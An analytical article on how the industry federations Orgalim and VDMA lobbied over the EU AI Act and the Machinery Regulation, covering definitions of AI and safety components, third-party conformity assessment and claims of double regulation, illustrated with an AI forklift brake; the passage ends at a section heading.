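# Orgalim and VDMA on the EU AI Act and machinery law

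## The two federations, their leaders and the two laws

Orgalim and VDMA are trade associations that represent European makers of machinery, electrical equipment and metal products. Orgalim works in Brussels, mostly on behalf of national associations. VDMA, the German machinery federation, is based in Frankfurt and is one of Orgalim's most prominent members. In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence. The EU already had a safety law for machines, and the two federations argued that the AI Act would regulate the same machines a second time. They asked for narrower rules, simpler procedures and later deadlines, and in July 2026 an amendment to the Act gave them part of this.

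### Members and governance

Most of Orgalim's members are themselves associations. Orgalim (2023) counted 49 of them in 22 countries, representing more than 770,000 companies and 11.19 million employees. Sources differ on annual turnover. Orgalim's *Ulrich Adam*, the biography of its current director general, gives around €2,000 billion, while Millennium Prize's *Malte Lohan*, a biography of his predecessor, gives €2,906 billion for almost the same number of jobs. The higher figure includes the information and communications industry, which may account for some of the gap.

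VDMA's members are companies. It had 3,659 members at the end of 2025, all but ten of them firms or other organisations, according to its entry in the lobby register of the German parliament, the Bundestag (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). It has 35 specialist associations for branches of the industry. Membership fees supplied €81.3 million of its €87.4 million income in 2025, according to its accounts (VDMA, 2026). It has more than 500 staff worldwide, according to VDMA's *Shaping tomorrow's mechanical and plant engineering together*.

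VDMA often argues on behalf of small firms. About 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, according to the preamble of the European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). VDMA's *Wachstumsimpulse schaffen, Reformen umsetzen!* (2026), a brochure of policy positions, gives the figure as 97%. The EU defines these companies as having fewer than 250 employees, with ceilings on turnover or assets. Both percentages describe the whole European sector, not the membership of either federation. Because they count companies rather than output, they don't show how much of the industry's AI comes from small firms.

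The members are interested in AI. In a 2025 survey that the VDMA brochure cites, more than 90% of 195 companies wanted to introduce AI in their processes, products or services by 2028. The biggest obstacle was a shortage of qualified staff, which 45% of 144 respondents named.

Orgalim has both a chair and a president, and its *Governance* explains the difference. The members meet twice a year in the General Assembly, which elects the chair. The chair, currently Benoît Lavigne, chief executive of the French federation FIEEC, leads the Board of Directors. The president leads a separate Council of national presidents and industrialists, which gives strategic advice and provides access at the top political level. Specialists from the member associations write the policy positions in working groups, and a Brussels secretariat of over 30 people, led by the director general, presents those positions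 to the EU institutions.

VDMA can therefore shape what Orgalim argues through its experts, who can sit in the working groups, and its executive director, Thilo Brodtmann, who sits on the board. The board has twelve directors, all from full members (Orgalim, 2026). A second German, Wolfgang Weber, represents ZVEI, the electrical industry's association. VDMA thus has influence over Orgalim but falls well short of controlling it. Oddly, VDMA's register entry of June 2026 lists twelve memberships, including WindEurope and the plastics-machinery association EUROMAP, but not Orgalim.

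### Declared lobbying

VDMA declares its lobbying in two registers. The German one covers contacts with the Bundestag and the federal government. The figures below come from the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht* (2022 and 2023), its *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024), and two entries from March and June 2026.

| Year | Declared spending (€ million) | Declared staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4.72–4.73 | 141–150 people |
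| 2022 | 4.39–4.40 | 91–100 people |
| 2023 | 4.26–4.27 | 14.89 full-time equivalents |
| 2024 | 4.69–4.70 | 16.08 full-time equivalents |
| 2025 | 4.24–4.25 | 15.35 full-time equivalents |

The reported number of staff falls sharply after 2022 because staff are now counted in full-time posts rather than people. The June 2026 entry still names 115 people who lobby directly, averaging about an eighth of a full-time post each. Spending shows no surge around the AI Act, but one would be hard to see because the total covers 123 legislative projects, from immigration law to fluorinated gases.

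The best available figures for Brussels are older. The spreadsheet *Hydrogen lobby (and other sectors) as part of the top-100 EU lobby* draws on LobbyFacts, a database that republishes entries from the EU Transparency Register. As of 8 September 2023, it showed VDMA with €3.5 million in annual costs, 20.25 full-time equivalents and 44 meetings with the Commission. By those figures, VDMA put more staff time into Brussels than into Berlin but spent somewhat less money there. Orgalim's governance page lists its EU register number but no budget, so the size of its secretariat is the closest measure of its capacity.

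None of these sums is precise. Organisations declare their own spending in the EU register, which LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) describes as "riddled with inaccurate data". LobbyControl, which campaigns for tighter lobbying rules, suspects some large lobbies of declaring too little and at least 16 organisations of declaring implausibly much. For scale, it lists Meta, the biggest corporate spender, at more than €10 million a year.

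### The leaders

Malte Lohan became Orgalim's director general in 2018, after working in corporate affairs at the brewer AB InBev, and held the post throughout the AI Act's passage through the EU institutions. In November 2024 he became chief executive of the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU, 2024). Ulrich Adam took over at Orgalim in March 2025. He had run spiritsEUROPE, the distillers' association, since 2017. Before that he spent four years as secretary general of CEMA, the agricultural machinery makers' association, so he already had experience with product approval and technical standards.

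Rada Rodriguez, chief executive of the lighting company Signify GmbH, was president of Orgalim for four years. On 17 November 2023 the General Assembly elected Javier Ormazabal, who heads the Spanish industrial group Velatia, to succeed her.

Karl Haeusgen was president of VDMA when the Commission proposed the AI Act, and Bertram Kawlath succeeded him in 2024. The permanent staff have changed less. VDMA's *Press* lists Brodtmann as executive director and Hartmut Rauen as his deputy. Both men are among VDMA's 115 lobbyists in the Bundestag register.

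There seems to be little public record of Lohan's views on AI regulation. Neither AmCham EU's announcement nor the Millennium Prize biography mentions the subject, and Orgalim made its case in those years mainly in association papers. In his first interview, Orgalim's *Meet our new Director General* (2025), Adam was asked which piece of legislation would do most for competitiveness. He chose the EU's carbon border levy and called for its withdrawal. He mentioned AI twice, once as a consumer of energy and once as a promising technology, but did not mention the AI Act.

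VDMA's leaders have been similarly general. In his foreword to the 2026 brochure, Kawlath called for a fundamental overhaul of regulation to make it practicable and open to innovation, without singling out AI. The federation was blunter under its own name. VDMA's *European Office* carries the headline "Uncontrolled spread in digital legislation must be cut back" and welcomes the Commission's withdrawal of a proposed directive on AI liability, which would have made it easier to claim damages for harm from AI systems. It also praises EU plans to spread AI in industry.

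### How EU product law works

Much of the dispute turns on a model of regulation that both federations know well and that VDMA openly admires. The New Legislative Framework, or NLF, is the EU's common pattern for product law. It has been in use since 2008 and builds on principles from the 1980s. A product passes through it in this order:

1. The law sets essential requirements. These describe a result, such as protection from moving parts, and leave the design to the manufacturer.
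2. European standards organisations work out the technical detail. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it enjoys a presumption of conformity: authorities must assume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Such harmonised standards are voluntary, and a manufacturer may prove safety in another way. Where standards are missing or inadequate, some laws allow the Commission to write common specifications itself.
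3. The manufacturer assesses the risks of the product, decides which requirements apply and compiles the technical documentation.
4. The product goes through conformity assessment. For most machines the manufacturer does this alone. For some products the law demands a third-party assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task.
5. The manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, which opens the whole single market to the product. National authorities can still test it later and order it off the market.

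The fourth step matters most to machine builders, because an outside assessment costs money and delays the first sale. VDMA calls the NLF a success story in its brochure and rejects third-party certification in the same chapter. It argues that certification cannot replace market surveillance and that authorities should do more to catch unsafe products already on sale. The preamble of the new machinery law partly supports VDMA's position on certification by describing the manufacturer as best placed to carry out the assessment. But the law makes exceptions, including one for machine learning.

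### The Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, follows the NLF pattern and replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. One reason for the reform was a February 2020 Commission report that found gaps in the existing rules on AI, connected devices and robotics. The new law therefore treats software as a safety component when it performs a safety function and a supplier sells it separately. It also requires manufacturers to consider in their risk assessment how a machine's behaviour may change after sale.

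Two annexes of the Machinery Regulation recur throughout the dispute. Annex III contains the essential health and safety requirements for all machines. Many are old and cover mechanical matters such as guards, emergency stops, stability and noise. New ones require manufacturers to protect safety-related software against corruption and to ensure that a control system that develops its own behaviour does not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space.

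Annex I is a list of machines and components that need special assessment, in two parts.

- **Part A** has six categories, and a notified body must always take part in the assessment. Vehicle lifts are in this group. So are safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machines with such systems built in, though for the machine the duty extends only to the learning system.
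- **Part B** has nineteen, including many saws and presses. Here the manufacturer may do the assessment alone if it follows harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body.

A machine outside Annex I stays with the manufacturer's own assessment.

### The AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies to AI in every sector, from recruitment software to surgical robots. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, as European Commission's *AI Act* sets out. At the top are prohibited practices such as social scoring. Next come high-risk systems, which are legal but face the strictest requirements. Some uses are high-risk because of where they occur, for example in hiring or education. For products the test is in Article 6(1), and it has two conditions, both of which must hold:

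- The AI system is a safety component of a product under one of the EU laws in the Act's own Annex I, or is itself such a product.
- That product must undergo third-party conformity assessment under the law in question.

Exactly what counts as a safety component is in dispute, and the 2026 amendment changed the wording.

A high-risk system must satisfy Articles 9 to 15. In order, these cover risk management, data quality and governance, technical documentation, automatic logging, information for the companies that use the system, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act takes its methods for showing compliance from the NLF, including harmonised standards and the CE marking.

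The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation each have an Annex I in two parts, but the two annexes are unrelated. The AI Act's annex is a list of product laws. In the 2024 text, Section A listed twelve NLF laws, starting with machinery and including those on toys, lifts and medical devices. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products under these laws. Section B covers sectors with their own approval systems, such as cars, aircraft and railways, where the requirements take effect only when the EU writes them into the sector's own rules. The section a law is in therefore determines whether manufacturers have to work with the AI Act itself or only with the legislation they already know.

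Under the 2024 text, both laws could apply to the same safety system. Suppose a packaging robot uses machine learning to watch the area around its arm and stop the arm when a person comes near. If that system counts as "self-evolving", Part A of the Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess it. That requirement meets the second condition of Article 6(1) of the AI Act, so the system must also satisfy Articles 9 to 15 of that Act.

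The main dates are these:

- **April 2021:** The Commission proposes the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation on the same day.
- **June 2023:** Parliament and Council, the EU's two lawmaking chambers, adopt the Machinery Regulation.
- **August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force. Its high-risk rules for products are due to apply three years later, in August 2027.
- **February 2025:** The first prohibitions in the AI Act take effect.
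- **November 2025:** The Commission proposes to amend the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI.
- **July 2026:** The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, enters into force on the 27th, less than six months before the Machinery Regulation begins to apply.

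## Which AI in a machine counts as high-risk

A forklift example illustrates most of the disagreement between the federations and their critics. In an August 2026 article for Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) imagines a truck whose AI detects imminent collisions and triggers the emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, but the AI fails to recognise a person and the brake doesn't engage. The driver stops the truck just in time, but no record shows whether the fault lay in the sensors, the training data or the AI itself.

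Whether the AI Act treats such a system as high-risk depends on four disputed concepts: "AI system", "safety component", "self-evolving behaviour" and third-party conformity assessment. The federations tried to narrow all four. By contrast, a second system on the same truck reads vibration data and recommends when to replace a worn bearing, a use known as predictive maintenance.

### What counts as AI

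The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI as software that was developed with a method from an annexed list and could generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The list had three groups: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, and statistical methods, including search and optimisation. The logic-based group included expert systems, which apply rules written by human specialists.

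In its amendments of 9 March 2022, Orgalim (2022) asked lawmakers to cut the list to machine learning alone. It argued that expert systems had been in use since the 1960s without creating risks and biases, and that the long list would make AI indistinguishable from ordinary data analysis. Its examples were software that schedules hospital appointments and programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run safety functions in many machines. Orgalim also preferred the Council's draft definition, under which AI is a "system" that receives data, infers how to reach an objective and generates outputs. It added an "and" so that all three conditions had to be met.

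Orgalim's concern about breadth was reasonable, because a program that fits a trend line to vibration data could have counted as AI under the Commission's list. But the deletion would have made the law depend on a system's method rather than its danger, and a faulty rule-based controller can injure someone as badly as a faulty neural network.

Lawmakers dropped the list. The 2024 Act instead defines AI mainly by its capacity to infer from inputs how to generate outputs, which probably leaves out a controller that only executes fixed, human-written rules. Expert systems can still qualify. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adds an annex that sorts AI into types for the designation of notified bodies, and one of its codes covers expert systems, search and optimisation. Orgalim therefore got the "system" that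 "infers" but not the exclusion of older methods. The forklift's person detection likely uses machine learning, which is AI under every version of the definition.

### What counts as a safety component

The Commission's 2021 definition covered any component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property, and the 2024 Act kept both criteria.

Orgalim's amendment left the definition alone and changed Article 6 so that an AI system in a product would be high-risk only if it was "the only" safety component. Orgalim reasoned that AI does not automatically make a product unsafe, because other protective measures are often in place, and that it often makes machines safer by removing the operator from the danger zone. Both points are fair, but the amendment goes much further than they do. Engineers usually build in several layers of protection, and a forklift with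 an AI brake may also have a seat restraint and an overhead guard. The European Union's Machinery Regulation lists restraint systems and structures against falling objects as safety components. Read literally, Orgalim's test would exempt the AI brake because the truck has a seat belt, even though a seat belt does not protect people on foot.

During the 2026 negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, VDMA proposed a different wording, under which a safety component should be a part "not necessary in order for that product to function", or one that normal components could replace for that purpose. It took the phrase from the Machinery Regulation because it wanted the two definitions to match. VDMA's main demand was that the Act should not apply directly to machinery, and the new wording was a fallback.

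They would have matched only in part. The machinery definition also requires that a supplier sells the component separately. There, the phrase helps to distinguish a protective device, such as a light curtain, from an ordinary working part, such as a motor. In the AI Act, it would have helped to decide which AI is high-risk. The forklift's brake would still qualify, since the forklift can drive and lift without it. But if a single AI system both steered a driverless truck and avoided people, the truck could not function without it. That system might not qualify unless a normal component could take its place. Oddly, the case for strict rules would weaken as a machine depended more on its AI. VDMA's draft also leaves it unclear whether the phrase limits the whole definition or only the part about safety functions. If it limits only that part, the driverless truck's AI would still qualify because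 its failure endangers people.

The enacted text contains neither Orgalim's "only" nor VDMA's phrase. Article 3(14) keeps the two alternatives and ties the first to intended purpose: a component has a safety function if it is there to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. Other parts of the European Union's amendment narrow the term in practice:

- Under recital 7, the provider, meaning the company that supplies the AI system, determines the intended purpose. Building AI into a regulated product is not enough to give it a safety function.
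- Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
- Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

ETUC objects to any further narrowing. In Social Europe it warns that obstacle detection, collision avoidance and pedestrian recognition could drop out of the high-risk category, along with the forklift's brake. The 2026 definition does not seem to exclude the brake, because the brake exists to prevent injuries. But the provider controls the intended purpose, so a manufacturer could market the brake as driver assistance and argue that a truck whose AI brake fails is no more dangerous than a truck without one. Article 6(1b) should rule out that argument, since drivers come to rely on such systems, but no court has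 yet ruled on the new wording.

### Can AI that only recommends do harm?

Orgalim's broadest amendment was an exemption for what it called "non-deciding AI". AI would never be high-risk if its output was a recommendation that a person had to turn into a decision, or if it did not lead to autonomous decisions or actions by the overall system. Orgalim argued that such AI "cannot be harmful on its own", because the human has a duty not to apply a dangerous recommendation.

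The argument works best for the maintenance system, because a technician who is advised to replace a sound bearing can inspect it and decline. It works badly for a changed version of the forklift, in which the AI sounds an alarm and leaves the braking to the driver. If the AI fails to detect the colleague and doesn't sound the alarm, the driver has no recommendation to refuse, and may have been watching less carefully because the alarm normally works. Orgalim's reasoning covers bad advice but doesn't address missed warnings, which are the more dangerous failure in a warning system.

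It also conflicts with established principles of machine safety. Under the EU Machinery Regulation, manufacturers must first eliminate hazards, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risks. They must also build control systems so that reasonably foreseeable human errors do not lead to hazardous situations. A manufacturer therefore cannot simply make the operator responsible for catching the machine's mistakes.

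The proposed exemption would also have applied beyond machines, to the Act's separate list of sensitive uses. Software that ranks job applicants for a human recruiter could therefore have been exempt. Lawmakers did not adopt the proposal. Article 6(3) of the Act does exempt some systems on that list that pose no significant risk, but this exemption does not cover safety components in products.

### Self-evolving behaviour

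The Commission's 2021 machinery proposal did not distinguish between AI that keeps learning and AI that does not. Its list of products needing special assessment included software that ensures safety functions, "including AI systems", and machinery with such systems built in. The European robotics association euRobotics noted in its analysis that robot systems as such still needed no certification, but it expected the new entries to make approving AI for safety tasks "very complex".

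Orgalim wanted Article 6 of the AI Act to include "evolving behaviour" as an additional condition for high-risk AI, which would exclude "traditional deterministic systems" that do not change their behaviour based on input data. The AI Act does not include that condition, but Orgalim got much of what it wanted through the Machinery Regulation. The only AI listed in Part A of that regulation's Annex I is safety components and built-in safety systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Because Article 6(1) of the AI Act depends on whether product law requires an outside assessment, this narrower list also reduced the range of AI in machines that counts as high-risk.

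It is uncertain whether "self-evolving" covers a model that no longer learns once it is in use. Many manufacturers would presumably train a person detector in the laboratory and then freeze it before installing it in the truck. The preamble of the European Union's Machinery Regulation supports both readings. Recital 55 excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to execute certain automated functions. A frozen model fits the first half of that description, but nobody programmed it in the ordinary sense. Recital 54 justifies the outside check by citing data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. A frozen neural network can be as opaque and as dependent on its data as one that keeps learning. In ETUC's scenario, bad training data may have caused the failure, and freezing the model would not fix that.

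### The fight over outside assessment

Under the 2006 Machinery Directive, manufacturers of listed machines could assess conformity themselves if harmonised standards covered all the relevant requirements. In April 2021, the Commission proposed abolishing that option for every machine on the list. Orgalim objected the same day in *Machinery Regulation* (2021) that outside assessment increases costs, paperwork and time to market. In August, Orgalim (2021) asked to keep "module A", the procedure in which the manufacturer assesses the product alone. On 4 October, it joined sixteen other associations in rejecting the change, according to Agence Europe's *'machinery' directive, industry publishes priorities for future regulation* (2021).

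The fullest version of the case is Orgalim's *Mandatory third party certification is a step backwards* (2021), dated 11 October. Its main arguments are these:

- **Safety:** No data show more accidents, or less conformity, with machines that manufacturers assessed themselves. Notified bodies use the same standards, and authorities have found some certified machines to be non-compliant.
- **Cost:** The Commission put the cost at 1% of a machine's price. Orgalim replied that this leaves out staff, logistics and 10 to 15 weeks or more of extra lead time. In some sectors certification costs €10,000 to €40,000, and for custom-built equipment it can reach 5% to 40% of the value.
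- **Competence:** Notified bodies vary considerably in knowledge and often struggle to assess new technologies such as AI.
- **Standards:** If following a standard no longer spares a manufacturer the outside check, companies have less reason to follow standards or help write them.

Orgalim also disliked the label "high-risk machinery". It argued that the term misleads customers and damages manufacturers' reputations, because the law already forbids the sale of machines that pose a high risk.

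The argument about standards is good for saws and presses, where standards are well established. The safety argument is weaker than it looks, because an absence of data does not show that self-assessment is equally safe. Orgalim gives no source for its cost figures, though a fixed fee plausibly weighs most on custom-built products. The whole case is harder to make for AI, because it assumes standards that a manufacturer can follow. Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues were still asking in *Safe machines* (2021) whether the EU drafts contained clear and verifiable criteria for letting AI perform safety functions. Without such criteria, neither a manufacturer nor a notified body has much to test against.

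Some governments had similar doubts about the Commission's plan. Sweden wanted to keep the directive's limits on outside assessment, according to comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Machinery Regulation* (2022). The final law kept self-assessment for Part B, which includes most of the traditional machines, but not for Part A, which includes self-evolving safety functions. However, a machine does not need a second certification solely because it contains an already certified component.

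VDMA returned to the subject in 2026, proposing a change to Article 43(3) of the AI Act. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. Under the 2024 text, a manufacturer whose product contained high-risk AI could use that option only if it had also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's high-risk requirements. Those AI standards were late, so manufacturers risked being unable to use the option. VDMA's version would also have accepted "other recognised means" under the product law. VDMA also supported clarifying that high-risk AI in a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to go to a notified body.

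The enacted Article 43(3) includes the clarification in almost the same words, but it omits the "other recognised means" and keeps "only if". A manufacturer may therefore formally choose self-assessment but still needs AI standards or common specifications to use it. Article 43(3) no longer matters directly for machines, because the same amendment moved them to Section B, but it still matters for products that stayed in Section A, such as lifts and toys.

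### The forklift under each version

Assume that the truck's manufacturer built both AI systems into the truck itself. The results are as follows.

| Version | AI emergency brake | Predictive maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Orgalim's test, 2022 | Not high-risk if the truck has any other safety component | Not high-risk, because it only recommends |
| AI Act, 2024 | A safety component; high-risk if "self-evolving" | Normally not a safety component |
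| VDMA's wording, 2026 | Same result, because the truck works without the brake | Normally not a safety component |
| Amended Act, 2026 | Same result, with more weight on the intended purpose | Excluded, unless its failure would endanger people |

Since 2024, the brake's classification has therefore depended more on the second condition of Article 6(1), the outside assessment, than on the definition that ETUC worries about. An ordinary forklift is in neither part of the machinery list. If the built-in detector is frozen, and if frozen models are not self-evolving, no outside assessment is required and the brake is not high-risk, however many people depend on it.

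The answer may change if the manufacturer buys the same detector from a supplier. Part B includes "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons", and such a device, sold separately, must be assessed by a notified body unless its maker follows suitable standards. An assessment that the maker can avoid probably still satisfies Article 6(1), because otherwise the rule in Article 43(3) on avoiding it would have nothing to apply to. The same model could then be high-risk when a supplier sells it but not when the truck manufacturer develops it.

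The maintenance system is easier to classify, but some cases are still unclear. A tool that predicts bearing wear to reduce downtime is performance optimisation. If the tool instead monitors the brakes or lifting chains, and the operator relies on it in place of routine inspections, a missed warning could injure someone. Article 6(1b) could then make it a safety component, although it would still have to meet the second condition to count as high-risk.

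### Why the definition still matters for machines

Since July 2026 the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, but the Act's classification still does. The EU's amendment requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028. This duty covers AI systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act because they are safety components of machinery or are themselves machinery products. If the forklift's brake falls outside Article 6(1), the Commission does not have to add requirements for it.

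For products in Section B, Article 2(2) of the AI Act lists the few provisions that apply. The list includes Article 6(1) but not the amendment's new paragraphs 6(1a) and 6(1b), which explain what a safety component is. The sensible reading is that these paragraphs apply anyway, since Article 6(1) cannot work without the concept they clarify. On a strictly literal reading, machine builders could not rely on the exclusion for convenience functions, and unions could not rely on the clause that brings dangerous systems back in.

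The list in Annex I of the European Union's Machinery Regulation can also change. The Commission may add categories, remove them or move them between the list's two parts, based on the probability and severity of harm. If it added all AI that detects people to Part A, the forklift's brake would need assessment by a notified body whether or not the model still learns, and would therefore meet the second condition of Article 6(1) of the AI Act.

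## The argument that machines would be regulated twice

During the 2026 negotiations Hartmut Rauen, VDMA's deputy executive director, called the Digital Omnibus the last chance to avert "burdensome double regulation" of AI in machinery, according to PlasticPortal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*. The phrase combines three claims:

1. Machinery law already covers the safety risks of AI in machines.
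2. A second law therefore means a second set of paperwork and assessment.
3. The remedy is to let machinery law govern.

The claims need to be tested separately, because machinery law could have gaps even if manufacturers end up doing some of the paperwork twice. If they do, letting them combine the paperwork might solve the problem while keeping both laws.

### Does machinery law already cover AI?

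Orgalim made the first claim two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. In February 2019 the Commission was considering a revision of the Machinery Directive, and Orgalim (2019) went through the directive clause by clause to show that it already applied to AI. For example, a machine must not start while someone is in the danger zone, and that rule applies equally to control systems run by AI. Control systems must also withstand external influences, which Orgalim read as including cyberattacks. Software faults must not create hazards, so manufacturers program the AI to shut the machine down. Orgalim concluded that the directive did "not present any legal gaps" and needed no revision.

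The central argument is sound because the directive prescribes results and leaves the technology open. A robot that hits someone is unsafe whether the cause is a worn cable or a neural network. But Orgalim also relied on assumptions about AI that are harder to accept. It wrote that the learning phase ends before the machine goes into service, yet in the same paper it described machines that learn new patterns during operation, for example to find the best temperature in a gas turbine. It also assumed that the manufacturer knows the machine's risks when assessing them. That is reasonable for a blade or a press, but a vision system can misread a scene unlike anything in its training data even when every part works as built, so there is no fault to trigger the shutdown.

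The Commission's report of February 2020 found gaps, and the federations' argument shifted over the next few years. On the day of the two proposals, Orgalim's *European Regulation on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) asked for consistency between them and for assurance that industrial AI would not count as high-risk, but did not yet complain of duplication. That September, VDMA's *Vorschlag für ein EU-KI-Gesetz* (2021) supported an EU law on AI and endorsed principles such as good data management, but objected that machine builders faced extra work even where the Machinery Directive already applied. By March 2022 Orgalim was arguing that the directive's essential requirements already took account of the risks behind Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act.

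VDMA's robotics association went further in a joint appeal with the International Federation of Robotics, EUnited Robotics and the investment firm REInvest Robotics. According to Robotics & Automation News' *Proposed new European laws will cause ‘severe damage’ to industry*, the four wanted to limit the AI Act to essential human-rights risks. In the same article, REInvest's chief executive, Esben Østergaard, called the existing directive's approach "sufficient".

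Orgalim's *Industry calls on EU legislators to respect principles* (2022) summarises a more moderate joint statement of 30 September 2022. The statement's twelve signatories included Orgalim, the machine-tool association CECIMO and MedTech Europe, but not VDMA. They supported building the AI Act on the New Legislative Framework and warned that the Act's requirements might duplicate or contradict those in sector law.

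VDMA sent a six-page paper on the Act to members of the Bundestag in March 2025. In its summary of the paper in the Lobbyregister, VDMA again supports common EU rules and justifies them mainly by the threat to fundamental rights. The federations thus seem to have intended the AI Act to protect fundamental rights and machinery law to cover physical safety.

That division works only if machinery law contains the necessary safety rules. The table compares the AI Act's high-risk requirements with Annex III of the EU Machinery Regulation, and with Annex IV for documentation. The last column is a judgement about safety risks only, since machinery law does not deal with discrimination or other fundamental rights issues.

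| AI Act | Nearest rule in the Machinery Regulation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Art. 9, risk management | Risk assessment before sale, including foreseeable changes in the machine's behaviour | Largely covered |
| Art. 10, data quality and governance | No quality requirement for training data | Absent |
| Art. 11, technical documentation | Technical file; for some sensor-controlled machines it describes data, testing and validation | Partly covered |
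| Art. 12, automatic logging | Records of software changes, kept for five years; records of safety decisions by self-evolving systems, kept for one year | Partly covered |
| Art. 13, information for users | Instructions on intended use and remaining risks, but no accuracy figures for AI | Partly covered |
| Art. 14, human oversight | Stop controls; the ability to correct self-evolving machines; remote supervision of autonomous mobile machines | Largely covered |
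| Art. 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Protection against faults, corruption and foreseeable attacks, but no required level of accuracy | Partly covered |

The overlap is considerable, so the federations had a point. But much of it comes from rules that were new in 2023, including those on logging, malicious attacks and self-evolving behaviour. Orgalim was describing the 2006 directive, which did not explicitly contain any of these. The 2023 revision, which Orgalim had called unnecessary, is therefore the best evidence for its argument.

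The trade unions' reply, ETUC's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), argues that moving machinery out of the Act's direct reach leaves workers' safeguards unsettled until 2028. In its forklift example, the driver has no record of why the brake failed. Machinery law does require such a record if the system is self-evolving. However, the manufacturer keeps it only to prove conformity when an authority asks, so the driver and the safety representative gain no right to see it. If the model no longer learns once it is in use, the duty may not apply. The unions are therefore right that protection is missing, but they would be wrong to say that machinery law has no AI-specific duties.

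The clearest gap in Annex III is training data. A manufacturer must make the machine safe, which may require careful work on the data, but Annex III doesn't specify what that work involves. Whether this matters depends on how well inspectors can judge a finished system by testing it. They can learn nearly everything about a light curtain this way, but a test of a person detector covers only the people, clothing and lighting that somebody thought to include. This is the strongest reason for regulating how the developer built the detector as well as how it performs.

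### Orgalim's objections to three requirements

In its 2022 amendments, Orgalim also argued that some of the AI Act's requirements were unworkable. This complaint is different from the one about duplication, and the two are not always consistent.

Article 10 of the Commission's draft required training data sets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Orgalim replied that nobody can prove a data set is error-free or complete, and asked lawmakers to delete those words. It was right about the draft, because no real collection of images could have met that standard. Lawmakers kept the words but required data to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible" for the system's purpose.

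Orgalim did not ask to delete the rest of the article, and it called the data-governance rules in Article 10(2) sufficient to keep errors down. It thus accepted a duty that has no counterpart in machinery law's Annex III, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that machinery law already covered everything in Articles 9 to 15. It also conceded that how machine-learning methods produce their results cannot be fully explained, although three years earlier it had assumed that manufacturers know the risks of their machines.

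Article 14 of the draft AI Act required that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. Orgalim called this problematic because AI in industry and agriculture mainly concerns driverless machines. It wanted oversight only where the risk analysis under product law showed a need for it.

A supervisor with a video feed and a remote stop can oversee a driverless tractor without watching its every movement, and the enacted article adjusts the oversight measures to the system's risk, autonomy and context. The European Union's Machinery Regulation also requires a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machines that lets a person receive information from the machine and stop it remotely. This requirement is much the same as the AI Act's, which supports the charge of duplication but weakens the claim that the oversight duty was unworkable.

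Both laws require a new conformity assessment when a product undergoes a "substantial modification" after sale. Orgalim wanted to delete this concept from the AI Act (Article 3(23)), arguing that product law should define what counts as substantial for each kind of product.

The federations' best example of a real conflict was the definition of a substantial modification, which differs between the two laws. The maker of a packaging robot might retrain its person detector on new images without having planned to do so when it sold the robot. Under the AI Act, the change is substantial if it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, including those on data. Under the Machinery Regulation, it is substantial only if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk and also makes new protective devices or similar measures necessary. The same update could therefore require a new assessment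 under only one of the two laws.

Deleting the concept of substantial modification would have been a poor solution, since a provider could then have had a carefully trained system assessed and replaced the model afterwards without a new assessment. The 2024 Act kept the concept but limited it to changes that the provider had not foreseen or planned in the first assessment. Machinery law has a similar limit, so the two tests are now closer but not the same.

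### What lawmakers concluded about overlap

Recital 37 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes the AI Act's requirements as complementing product laws "without duplicating them", because the requirements address bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, attacks and lack of transparency. In recital 42, however, lawmakers conceded that applying the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation together "might lead to overlaps".

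The second answer is closer to the truth for machines. Both laws cover protection against attacks and most of risk management. Recital 37 is more convincing on data and accuracy. The operative text also counts against the federations' first claim, because it obliges the Commission to add AI requirements to Annex III, which would be unnecessary if Annex III already covered them all. These requirements must reflect the relevant parts of Articles 8 to 15 and of four other articles, on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

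In the preamble of the 2023 machinery regulation, lawmakers noted that a machine with Wi-Fi may present risks that the regulation does not address, and that other EU laws on cybersecurity can apply as well. Machine builders have long had to comply with several product laws at once, so the complaint about the AI Act has to be that it works badly in combination with machinery law.

### Two laws, but not necessarily two files

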